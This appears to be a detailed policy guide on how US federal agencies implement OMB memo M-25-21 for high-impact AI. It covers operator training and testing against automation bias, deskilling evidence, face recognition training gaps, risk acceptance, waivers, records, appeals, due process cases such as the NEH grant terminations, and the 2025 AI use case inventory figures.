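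Section 7 of OMB's M-25-21 lists factors that create or worsen risk, and a trainer can turn several of them into exercises. One is using AI for a purpose its designers did not intend, as when a manager returns claimants' calls in order of their fraud scores. Another is deliberate manipulation. For example, a fraud ring might learn that the tool ignores small claims and split one large claim into six.

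Federal courses on face recognition vary widely in length. ICE's investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations, required a course of about three and a half hours on policy, limitations and privacy, and another hour on using Clearview AI. The Marshals Service's course takes about four hours and includes example searches, and staff discuss the results with the trainers. The FBI's takes 24 hours and teaches people to compare ears, eyes and mouths and to allow for aging. Only the FBI's course seems long enough to teach someone to reject a match by looking at the faces.

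GAO did not judge whether any of these courses was good enough, because there is no national training standard for face recognition. The Marshals Service also relies on Clearview AI's own course. A vendor knows its product best but has little reason to emphasize the product's mistakes, so an agency that uses a vendor's course should add its own examples of errors.

### Whether training reduces automation bias

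Teaching people about automation bias helps somewhat. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people monitor a simulated cockpit with an automated aid. Those who were trained about the bias followed the aid less often when it was wrong, but they were no better at noticing problems it had failed to report. If clerks responded the same way, they would confirm fewer wrong suspensions but still miss the fraud that the tool overlooked.

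Letting people experience a system's errors seems to work better than describing them, though the evidence is thin. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people on a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the aid give wrong advice during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not completely.

The experiment with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much their training helped.

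None of these experiments followed people for months, so they don't show how fast the benefit fades. Research on other skills gives a rough idea. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled earlier studies and found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it, and that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

Benefits clerks use the tool every day, but wrong flags are rare. Unless someone tells clerks what they missed, a year of experience can teach them mainly that the tool is usually right.

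### Testing operators on known cases

A seeded test in the live queue gives each clerk too few cases to show whether that clerk is qualified, so the agency needs a separate test for individuals. Suppose each clerk decides 40 invented files on a test copy of the system, and the tool's recommendation is wrong in 20 and right in 20. At 12 minutes a file, the test would take eight hours.

To pass, a clerk must reject at least 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations and no more than three of the 20 correct ones. A good clerk, who rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones, would pass about 90% of the time.

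A weaker clerk could also pass by luck, so anyone who fails should get a longer retest with new files and have to catch 28 of 40 wrong recommendations to pass.

| Share of errors the clerk really catches | Chance of catching at least 14 of 20 | Chance of catching at least 28 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 96% |
| 60% | 25% | 13% |
| 40% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

Before using the pass mark, the agency should have its best clerks take the test. If they can't catch 14 errors, either the files are unfair or the mark is too high. The agency should also treat a pass as a minimum, because errors are far more common in the test than in real work.

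The agency has to decide in advance what happens after a failure. A sensible sequence would be:

1. The clerk stops approving suspensions alone, and a second clerk countersigns each one.
2. A trainer goes through the missed files with the clerk.
3. The clerk takes the longer test within two weeks.
4. After a second failure, the clerk moves to work that does not involve approving the tool's output.

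If most clerks miss the same file, the agency should look at the course or the screen before it blames the clerks.

Unlimited retakes would defeat the purpose of the test, because a clerk who catches 60% of errors would have a 94% chance of scoring at least 14 out of 20 within ten attempts. ICE allowed unlimited retakes in its general training for new officers, which is not about AI. According to CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring* (2026), the DHS inspector general found that 3,516 recruits with police experience had graduated from an online program with no limit on exam attempts. One took an exam 32 times over three days before passing, and some finished the program in under two hours.

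### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill by relying on AI comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. It compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and in the three months after.

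Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The doctors were not randomly assigned to AI, and three months is a short period. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain the result. It found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

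A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
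|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant lasting change in either group's performance compared with the start, and so no evidence that the AI had taught the beginners or weakened the experts' skills.

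The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is still possible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and may have readjusted. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

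An agency can protect itself without settling the question. Before introducing the tool, it can test its clerks on some claims, then repeat the test twice a year with fresh claims and without the tool. If scores fall, clerks need more unaided work. Without the first test, the agency will have nothing to compare later scores with.

### What "periodic" should mean

OMB leaves the training interval to the agency. A fixed interval, such as a year, is easy to audit and counters gradual forgetting, but it works badly when the tool changes. If the vendor replaces the model two months after the annual course, clerks will review about 100,000 flags before anyone explains the new version's mistakes. If the agency retrains only after changes, a clerk who works with a stable tool might never be retrained. An agency should therefore retrain clerks both at a fixed interval and when the tool changes.

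Agencies should retrain operators, as well as run a new seeded test, after a "significant modification", since OMB's definition covers changes to the AI or its conditions of use that make earlier training misleading. OMB uses the term for reassessing impact, not for training, but an agency that finds its old training misleading could hardly claim that its operators still have "sufficient" training under practice (iv).

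To apply the definition, the agency can ask whether a clerk who follows last year's course would now make more mistakes.

| Change | Retrain before it takes effect? |
|---|---|
| A new model version with different error patterns | Yes |
| A threshold cut from 80 to 70, with the model unchanged | Yes, because more flags will be wrong |
| Use of the score in a second benefits program | Yes, because the context has changed |
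| A sharp rise in claimants with several short jobs | Probably, if the tool handles them badly |
| A new color scheme on the screen | No |

The fourth change would come from outside the agency without a release notice, so staff would have to detect it through monitoring. For the others, the person who approves releases should hold each one until the head of training has confirmed in writing that the course is still accurate or that clerks have had an update.

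A schedule for the benefits agency's 17 clerks might look like this.

| When | What | Hours per clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Before first access | Course on the tool and the 40-file test | 16, once |
| Monthly | Review of missed planted errors and new error patterns | 6 a year |
| Every six months | Ten claims investigated without the tool | 10 a year |
| Yearly | Refresher course and a new 40-file test | 10 a year |
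| Before a significant modification | Briefing and five to ten new practice files | 6 a year, for two changes |
| After 60 days away | Refresher course and the 40-file test | 10 each time |

Regular training would take 32 hours a year per clerk, or 544 hours for the team. That fits within the staffing example's allowance for leave, training and meetings. The 60-day limit is a judgment, since no research on tools like this one gives a better number. The agency should shorten the intervals if scores drop between tests, and could lengthen them if not.

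### Face recognition before training

GAO examined seven agencies in the Homeland Security and Justice departments that used commercial and nonprofit face recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. All seven began using the services without requiring any training in face recognition. The six with usable data ran about 60,000 of their roughly 63,000 searches without a training requirement.

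FBI program officials told the bureau's AI ethics council that staff in one unit had to take a course before using Clearview AI, but the bureau only recommended it. Across the FBI, 196 employees had accessed the service and ten had taken the course.

HSI did require training, and an administrator was supposed to check each person's certificates before opening an account. Even so, 15 of the 106 employees who used Clearview AI in the following year had not finished the training when they ran searches. Those 15 ran 569 of the 2,689 searches, an average of about 38 each, compared with 23 for trained staff. HSI officials did not know that untrained staff were running searches. Software that blocks logins without a current certificate would have prevented these searches.

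That fix works only for tools the agency knows about. Headquarters officials at three other agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Secret Service, did not know that employees were using face recognition services, because the employees had signed up for free trials. Together, the three agencies ran about 7,700 searches before stopping.

After the audit, the FBI made training mandatory in December 2023, and ICE introduced a process in June 2024 to ensure that only trained HSI staff can get Clearview AI accounts, with a yearly check. CBP stopped using the two services in the audit and built an online course for staff who plan to use any face recognition service. GAO has closed all its recommendations on training, and the three that remained open at its latest updates concern privacy.

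ICE officers were using Mobile Fortify while DHS still listed their training as in progress. ICE had fixed the problem of untrained use for one service, but Mobile Fortify did not use that service's accounts. An agency would do better to apply the training requirement to the task, so that nobody may act on a face match from any tool without training.

### Staff losses at the IRS

Training also depends on people who know the tool well enough to teach it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud. Most of those tools give a risk score or recommendation, and an official decides whether to open an audit or investigation, much as the benefits clerks do.

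Between January and May 2025, the IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full- or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. The team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its people. A technology team lost half of its staff and paused its support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. With hiring frozen, officials said the IRS would have to rely on training its current staff.

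GAO found that the IRS had not identified the AI skills it needed or planned how to fill the gaps, and concluded that training could close only some of them. The IRS agreed to identify the skills and make a plan. Its data chief described training in skills such as data literacy, which is closer to the general courses than to what practice (iv) requires of the officials who act on the scores.

GAO was mainly concerned with the people who build and govern the tools, but their departure affects operators too. Developers know which taxpayers a model tends to misjudge, and a trainer who can't ask them has to rediscover those patterns from complaints. IRS officials also expect fewer audits, which would leave them with less data for retraining their models. Fewer completed audits would also mean fewer test cases with known answers. An agency that expects to lose staff should have its developers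 write down each tool's known errors and set aside a few hundred finished cases for training before they leave.

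## Naming who is accountable, granting waivers and hearing appeals

When the benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, the clerk who approved the suspension is the easiest person to blame, but other officials chose the tool, decided how many clerks would check its output and accepted its error rate. Practice (v) requires "accountability" for high-impact uses without defining it, so the agency has to name those officials itself, preferably before anything goes wrong.

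### From the program office to the governance board

OMB divides responsibility for a high-impact use among several people and leaves something open about each.

| Role | Duty under M-25-21 | What OMB leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Program official | Answers for the results of the use | Who writes the impact assessment |
| Independent reviewer | Works in the agency, had no part in development, and identifies concerns and gaps | What expertise the reviewer needs, and whether the reviewer can block the use |
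| Risk acceptor | Receives the reviewer's comments and signs | Whether the signer must answer the comments |
| CAIO | Sets up the review process, tracks high-impact uses, certifies pilots and grants waivers | How to combine these duties with promoting AI |
| Governance board | Coordinates AI issues across the agency's offices, including legal, privacy and civil rights staff | Whether the board must consider individual uses |

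In the benefits agency, the payments director might propose the fraud tool and have staff write the impact assessment. A statistician from another office reviews it and objects that the clerks' catch rate comes from a test with only 60 planted errors. The agency must put the objection in the file and show it to the risk acceptor, who may then sign without responding. It would be better to require a written answer to each concern, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether the risk acceptor considered it.

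OMB prefers the signer to be someone accountable for the program's results, so the payments director could sign. The director knows the program best and has to deal with its failures. But payments directors are usually evaluated on money saved, which may not reflect the harm to a family that wrongly lost a month's income. If the director signs, the agency should also count wrongful suspensions in the director's performance review. If it won't, the director's superior should sign.

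The National Archives plans a stricter separation of duties. *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) describes three steps before any high-impact deployment: the system's owner assesses the risk, technical and cybersecurity teams validate the system, and a designated senior official accepts the risk in writing. The agency had no high-impact uses at the time, so the procedure was untested. The second step is probably the weakest, since cybersecurity staff are not well placed to judge whether a clerk could catch the system's mistakes.

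### What the signature covers

OMB requires "a signature from the individual accepting the risk" but does not prescribe any wording. Signing a sentence such as "I accept the residual risk" commits the signer to very little. The benefits agency could instead ask its signer to accept that the tool makes about 400 wrong recommendations a month, that clerks catch 60% of them, and that about 160 households a month will therefore wrongly lose a payment. The acceptance would hold only while at least 17 clerks review the flags and each file gets 12 minutes. If the team shrank to eight, someone would have to sign again. OMB already requires the impact assessment to include a schedule for reassessment, which should list staff cuts as a trigger.

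A security approval does not replace this signature, because a system can be secure against intruders and still flag the wrong people. OMB notes that accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from authorizing an information system, the process that ends in an "authority to operate". HHS's compliance plan of September 2025 blurs the two by giving the department's authority-to-operate process as an example of the minimum practices.

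The official who signs a decision must also have the power to refuse it. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in history and culture, ended more than 1,400 grants in letters bearing the name of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, had made the decisions. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

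Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the reasons for ending the grants. He asked DOGE to spare those whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but conceded that it was "your decision". DOGE staff rejected the request, drafted the letters and typed in his signature. McDonald was the accountable official on paper, but the judge looked at who could save a grant. An auditor can apply the same test to a risk acceptance by asking for an example of an AI use that the signer refused, delayed or made conditional.

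### When a clerk misses an error

A clerk who decides 600 files a month will see about 24 wrong flags and, at the team's catch rate, approve about 10 of them. The agency accepted those errors when it adopted the tool. If it disciplines a clerk because one of them reached the newspapers, it is punishing the clerk for bad luck, and other clerks will stop reporting mistakes the agency needs to know about.

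Clerks who approve files without opening them are at fault, and the access log will usually show it. If the clerk did open the wrongly approved file, the agency can disguise it and add it to the practice files of ten other trained clerks. This takes two hours of their time. If about four of them also approve it, the first clerk did no worse than the team normally does. If eight approve it, the problem is probably in the screen, the training or the tool, and the officials responsible for those should be held accountable.

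### Pilots

An agency may run a high-impact use without all seven practices if the use is a pilot or has a waiver. OMB sets four conditions for a pilot:

- the program is of limited scale and duration;
- the CAIO has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally;
- when possible, people who may interact with the AI get enough notice to decide whether to take part, and can opt in or out;
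- the agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

OMB sets no maximum size or length for pilots and does not forbid renewing them. Agencies must report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary of it, but OMB doesn't require either for pilots. A manager could therefore avoid the practices more quietly by repeatedly renewing a pilot than by requesting a waiver.

The benefits agency could make its pilot hard to extend by setting the software to stop after 600 recommendations or three months, whichever comes first. A blind review of all 600 would take 120 hours, the time one clerk has for reviews in a month. If the review found 24 errors, the 95% interval for the error rate would be 2.7% to 5.9%. The upper end is just under the 6% that officials tolerate, and the agency could then decide whether to move to full use.

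An opt-out for claimants would undermine fraud detection, because people committing fraud would use it. The agency can instead protect claimants by not acting on the tool's output during the three-month pilot. Some improper payments would continue during that time, as they did before the agency had the tool.

### Waivers

A Chief AI Officer (CAIO) may waive one or more practices for a specific AI application after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to ...". The finding must be based on a risk assessment of that system in the setting where it is used.

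| When | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver | The CAIO reports its scope, justification and evidence to OMB |
| Every year | The CAIO certifies that the waiver is still valid |
| After a significant change in the AI's conditions or context | The CAIO reassesses the waiver |
| While the waiver is active | The agency makes a summary and justification public, as far as law and policy allow |

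The list of deadlines at the end of M-25-21 gives a different schedule for reports to OMB, annually and 30 days after significant modifications. An agency can satisfy both schedules by reporting on every occasion listed in either.

Expense is not among the grounds for a waiver. A benefits agency with eight of the 17 clerks it needs might argue that proper review impedes critical operations, but it would struggle to call the impediment unacceptable because it could raise the tool's threshold and review fewer flags. However, OMB does not limit how many practices a CAIO may waive for one use, or how many times the CAIO may recertify a waiver.

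The CAIO cannot delegate waiver decisions, so a program office cannot excuse itself. This rule also concentrates power in an official whose job includes promoting AI. OMB lets agencies give the post to their chief information officer, and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., has done so. An official who holds both posts could waive the safeguards on systems that his or her own office runs.

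*OMB Guidance on Agency AI Compliance Plans per M-25-21* (2025) asked agencies to describe any waiver criteria of their own. The supervision agency answered that it grants waivers "only when necessary and justified", which is too vague to exclude any waiver. HHS was still planning to write its waiver procedure.

Kupor, the OPM director, attached a more useful form to the August 2026 hiring memorandum, with blanks for the practice, the ground and reason, the compensating controls, the scope and duration, and the reassessment. An agency might use it if a hurricane brought a rush of applications for emergency aid and its AI tool held 3,000 of them until a clerk had looked at each. At 12 minutes each, the reviews would take 600 hours. Twenty clerks borrowed from another program could do them in five days, but the tool's 16-hour training course would add at least two more days.

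| Blank in the form | Empty answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Training and related requirements | System-specific training under practice (iv), for 20 named clerks |
| Ground and reason | Training would impede critical operations because the tool is essential | Risk to rights would rise overall, because 3,000 families would wait two more days for emergency aid |
| Compensating controls | Human review remains in place | A two-hour briefing; borrowed clerks may release payments but not refuse them; trained clerks recheck 50 releases a day |
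| Scope and duration | The life of the system | This hurricane, for 30 days |
| Reassessment | Annually | Whenever the tool changes, or if the daily check finds more than five wrong releases |

The empty reason would fit any tool in any agency. Its compensating control is also circular, because it relies on human reviewers the agency has not trained. The sound version changes what the borrowed clerks may do, so that their worst mistake is making an improper payment rather than leaving a family without food.

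Requesting a waiver is safer because it lets the CAIO and OMB review the agency's reasoning. The agency could arguably skip the waiver by calling a two-hour briefing "sufficient" training for such a narrow task.

Kupor's form gives human review and certification, sampling and audit logs, and performance monitoring as examples of compensating controls. Human oversight and monitoring are already minimum practices, so an agency that lists them has mostly promised to follow the rest of the rule. A real compensating control would be something the agency would not otherwise have done.

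### Records that let someone check later

The Federal Records Act allows an agency to destroy a federal record only under a schedule the National Archives has approved. Under guidance the National Archives issued on 21 August 2026, whether AI material counts as a record depends on how staff use it. A fraud flag that a clerk relies on is a record, but a chatbot's answer that stays on the vendor's platform and that nobody acts on probably isn't.

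Under National Archives guidance, an audit trail of what employees do in an AI system is not automatically a record, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency uses it in an investigation. If no auditor has yet asked for the log of which documents each clerk opened, an agency could therefore arguably delete it. Under the same guidance, an agency should treat material as a record if it decides that it needs the material for legal or business reasons. Agencies with high-impact uses should make that decision about their logs in writing before they process the first case.

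Agencies may also discard "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they finish with them. Records they need to meet financial or legal obligations are excluded, so a flag that led to a suspension should not count as transitory while the claimant can still appeal.

| Question from an auditor | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who accepted the risk, and on what figures? | The signed impact assessment, with the reviewer's comments and the replies |
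| Why did the agency not follow a practice? | The pilot certification, or the waiver and its yearly recertifications |
| Was the clerk qualified on that day? | Dated course and test results |
| Did the clerk review the file? | The access log, and the clerk's reason beside the software's |

Existing records schedules cover records of testing and auditing AI and of training staff to use it. They do not cover internal AI policies or datasets that an agency keeps only to train a model, and the guidance does not name waivers or risk acceptances. The agency's records officer should decide how long to keep these records.

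Good records can hurt an agency in court. In the NEH case, the judge could quote the reasons ChatGPT generated because DOGE staff had copied them into spreadsheets. If the staff had only read the answers on a screen, the plaintiffs might never have seen them.

### Appeals as the last intervention

Section 4(b)(vi), the practice on appeals, lets an agency extend an existing appeal process if it does not burden people needlessly. Agencies must provide "timely" review, but only "when appropriate", and OMB does not explain either condition.

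For a claimant whose payment has stopped, the appeal officer is the last person in the agency who can still undo the tool's mistake. The officer can easily repeat the clerk's error if the file contains only the flag and the clerk's approval. To make a fresh decision, the officer needs:

- the claim, the wage record and the claimant's letters, and time to read them before looking at the flag;
- the software's reason, its version, and the error patterns that the agency knows about;
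- the first clerk's reason;
- whatever the claimant can add, such as a letter from an employer;
- the power to restore the payment that day.

The officer should not be the clerk who approved the suspension, or report to that clerk's supervisor.

Appeal officers, however good they are, can correct only the cases that reach them. Suppose that 30% of wrongly suspended claimants and 5% of correctly suspended claimants appeal, and that officers reverse 80% of the wrong suspensions they review and none of the correct ones. Appeals would then correct 24% of all wrong suspensions.

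| | Wrong suspensions | Correct suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| In effect after the clerks' review | 160 | 9,540 |
| Appealed | 48 | 477 |
| Reversed on appeal | 38 | 0 |

About 122 households would remain wrongly suspended. The appeal results would also be misleading to managers, because officers would reverse only 7% of the cases they heard, making the tool look accurate. Successful appeals would amount to 0.4% of all suspensions, while the true error rate was 1.6%.

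People fail to appeal because of illness, a move or a confusing letter, and many don't know there is anything to appeal. OMB no longer requires agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, although section 7 of M-25-21 recognizes that risks can arise when the people affected are unaware of the AI's influence. A rejected job applicant who receives a standard "not qualified" message can't tell that software overlooked the fourth page of the résumé. Kupor requires agencies to keep existing procedures for reconsidering adverse eligibility decisions, such as the redress procedure for veterans, but creates no new ones.

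An agency can partly make up for this by using each successful appeal to find similar errors. If an officer finds that the tool counted one job twice because an employer changed payroll companies, staff can search for every other suspension with the same pattern and restore those payments without waiting for the claimants to appeal. For decisions with the worst consequences, such as the loss of a household's whole income, a second clerk could review every case, even without an appeal.

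### What affected people can enforce

M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so nobody can sue an agency simply for breaking it. Kupor's hiring memorandum has a similar disclaimer. A claimant must base a lawsuit on a statute or the Constitution.

The Privacy Act governs the records that federal agencies keep about individuals. Congress amended it in 1988 to restrain computer matching, in which an agency compares sets of records to find people who, for example, draw a benefit while earning a wage. According to a Social Security Administration (1997) staff manual, before an agency takes adverse action based on information from a match, it must independently verify the data and give the person advance notice. An agency's Data Integrity Board, an internal panel that oversees matching, can waive the verification requirement in some cases.

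If the tool finds a second job in a state's wage records, a clerk who rereads the same record checks the tool's reading but not the data. Asking the employer or the claimant would verify the finding independently. If that took eight more minutes a file, the monthly work would rise from 2,000 hours to 3,333, and the benefits agency would need 28 clerks instead of 17. Writing to the claimant first would be cheaper, and the letter could also serve as the notice if it stated the finding and explained how to contest it.

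The duty has gaps. The matching rules, as published by the Department of Justice, exclude matches that an agency runs only on its own records, unless it aims to take action against federal personnel. The duty would therefore not cover a model that scores claims from the agency's own files, even though it covers a much simpler comparison with another agency's data. The act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, and a person who sues for damages generally has to show that the agency acted intentionally or willfully.

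Constitutional due process forbids the government to take away a person's property, which can include a benefit the person already receives, without fair procedures. Idaho's Medicaid program used automated decisions to cut the budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, and its notices did not explain the reductions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused to approve the notices because they left people unable to challenge the cuts effectively. On appeal, the state argued that lowering a budget did not deprive anyone of property (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015), but the Ninth Circuit sided with the participants.

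In 2016 District Judge B. Lynn Winmill ordered substantial additional safeguards, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. The group brought the case, so this is the winning side's account. Idaho later considered an assessment tool whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. A magistrate judge held that withholding it from them even during appeals "defies logic", ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported.

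The case involved a state, but federal agencies owe due process too. By the same reasoning, a letter containing only "your claim scored 91" would be inadequate. It would have to identify the employer and dates that the tool found, and the agency could not cite a vendor's trade secrets as a reason not to explain how the tool worked if the claimant asked. People who have only applied for a benefit or a job have much weaker protection, so the case would help a claimant whose benefits were suspended more than a rejected applicant.

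A court can also strike down a decision an agency made with AI. According to CBS News, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in the NEH case on 7 May 2026 that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection and had no basis in statute. The ruling did not rest on OMB's AI rules, and DOGE had sent most of the termination letters the day before OMB issued M-25-21.

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how a district court judge rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT's answers had only supplied context. The judge found that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. An agency that adopts a fraud score as its reason for stopping a payment could expect a similar ruling if it tried to blame the vendor, though a district court's ruling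 does not bind other judges.

Ascher points out that the plaintiffs had a written question asking the software to sort grants by viewpoint and written answers that cited race, which is extremely rare evidence in constitutional cases. A claimant who challenges a fraud score may have only a number. The humanities groups also had lawyers, and still waited a year from their first filing in May 2025 to the ruling. A household that relies on a benefit cannot wait that long after it is suspended, so in practice its protection depends on the clerk and the appeal officer.

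## What agencies have reported and auditors have found

Outsiders cannot observe the benefits agency's training course or shutdown drill, so they learn whether it follows the rule mainly from its yearly AI use case inventory and occasionally from an audit. Agencies' inventories cover thousands of systems, but they are self-reported.

### What OMB asks

For the 2025 inventory, agencies had to list AI uses that were in development, in a pilot, in operation or recently retired, with details such as the tool's purpose, vendor and outputs. For each high-impact use that was fully deployed, they also had to answer nine questions about risk, covering testing, the impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and feedback. Only the question on potential impacts required an answer in the agency's own words.

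OMB asks agencies one multiple-choice question about whether they have established "sufficient and periodic training" for operators, and another about whether the use has "an appropriate fail-safe". It does not ask about human oversight, although practice (v) requires it for every high-impact use, or about whether the agency has assessed its operators. The benefits agency could therefore give the same nine answers with eight rushed clerks as it would with 17.

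| Subject | Weakest arrangement that might pass as a "yes" | Evidence that would support the "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training | A vendor's video, once a year | Each clerk's test results, and software that locks out untrained staff |
| Fail-safe | An off switch that nobody has tried | The date of the last drill and how long the shutdown took |
| Human oversight | OMB does not ask | Number of reviewers, minutes per file and catch rate |

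An agency's "yes" on operator training can be true but misleading. ICE's investigative arm required a course for Clearview AI, but 15 of its 106 users ran searches without finishing it. "In progress" is a more credible answer because agencies have little reason to understate their safeguards. DHS's January 2026 report that it had not finished training Mobile Fortify operators is therefore credible even without an audit.

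Agencies may withhold an AI use from the public list where the law allows, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. Under OMB's rules, they may not withhold one to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. If a withheld use has a waiver, the agency must still publish how many such uses it has and how many practices it waived for each.

### The 2025 figures

OMB's consolidated file lists 3,611 AI uses, of which agencies classified 445 (12%) as high-impact. OMB last updated the file on 14 April 2026, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). News reports put growth since 2024 at between 69% and 105% because they use different totals for 2024. VA (215), Justice (114), DHS (55) and Energy (29) account for 93% of the high-impact uses.

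Agencies listed another 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but, on examination, were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the 2024 rules, said it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

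*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Wirtschafter, Brookings, 2026) also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had labeled 207 of them as affecting rights or safety in 2024. They kept 175 in the new high-impact category and downgraded 32, including nine Justice Department law enforcement tools. They upgraded eight others to high-impact, some in health care billing and diagnosis. More than half of the downgrades were again due to the principal-basis test. Brookings quotes the test as "the principal basis", but OMB's wording is "a principal basis", so any agency that applied "the" instead of "a" has exempted too many uses.

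An independent tabulation of OMB's file, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts the answers on safeguards for all 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
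| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Answers are blank for roughly seven in ten high-impact uses, which the tabulation's introduction misreports as seven in ten agencies. Many of these blanks are legitimate because agencies do not have to answer for pilots or tools still in development. VA, for example, had 90 high-impact uses in operation in April, so the other 125 on its list needed no answers. If VA left those 125 blank, they account for about two-fifths of the blanks on training.

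The share of deployed uses that have a safeguard is the most relevant measure. If other agencies had deployed the same proportion of their high-impact uses as VA, about 186 uses across the government would have needed answers about safeguards. Training would then be established for at most a quarter of them and a fail-safe for a fifth. This estimate is rough because VA's ratio may not hold at other agencies.

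Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. That figure probably describes the position before the April deadline. If all 90 of VA's uses had counted as complete, a rate above 85% would require more than 600 deployed high-impact uses, but there are only 445 high-impact uses in total, deployed or not. Brookings therefore either used data from before VA's update or treated answers such as "in progress" as missing.

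### After the April 2026 deadline

After the deadline of 3 April 2026, an agency that still had "in progress" next to a deployed use without a waiver was in effect admitting that it should have stopped that use. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied and compared their replies with their inventories.

| Agency | Its account | Its inventory |
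|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place; uses that fell short paused or ended | One high-impact use, which removes personal information |
| VA | Complied | Answers for all 90 deployed uses; four others moved back to development or retired |
| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring still in progress, independent review not completed |
| State | No uses decommissioned | One pilot retired; no appeal information for the other two |
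| GSA | No need to end any use so far | No risk labels |
| EPA | Still confirming the status of its uses | One use reclassified; one deployed use short of the requirements |
| Energy | No comment | Two deployed uses reclassified |

VA's result is the most convincing because the department both answered the questions and withdrew four tools. The withdrawals are meaningful only if staff stopped using the tools, which an auditor could check in the login records. VA's 90 uses did not include its clinicians' chat tools, which it had never classified as high-impact.

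NASA's account is hard to reconcile with its own inventory, since independent review and monitoring are both minimum practices.

The reclassified uses may have been mislabeled originally. Energy's were Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and EPA's was a records management system. An office assistant is usually not a principal basis for decisions about people, though VA's experience shows that it can become one. The practices may not have applied at Oak Ridge, because a contractor runs it. But when an agency reclassifies a use just before a deadline without a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the new label is correct or merely convenient.

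The one waiver that FedScoop describes is also at an Energy Department laboratory. The Chief AI Officer waived the independent review of a tool that Los Alamos uses to search documents for lessons learned. The inventory classifies the tool as not high-impact, and tools in that category need no waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that waivers could indicate "how risk management implementation is really going". Because there were so few waivers, most deployed uses that were still missing a required practice after the deadline had no formal permission to run.

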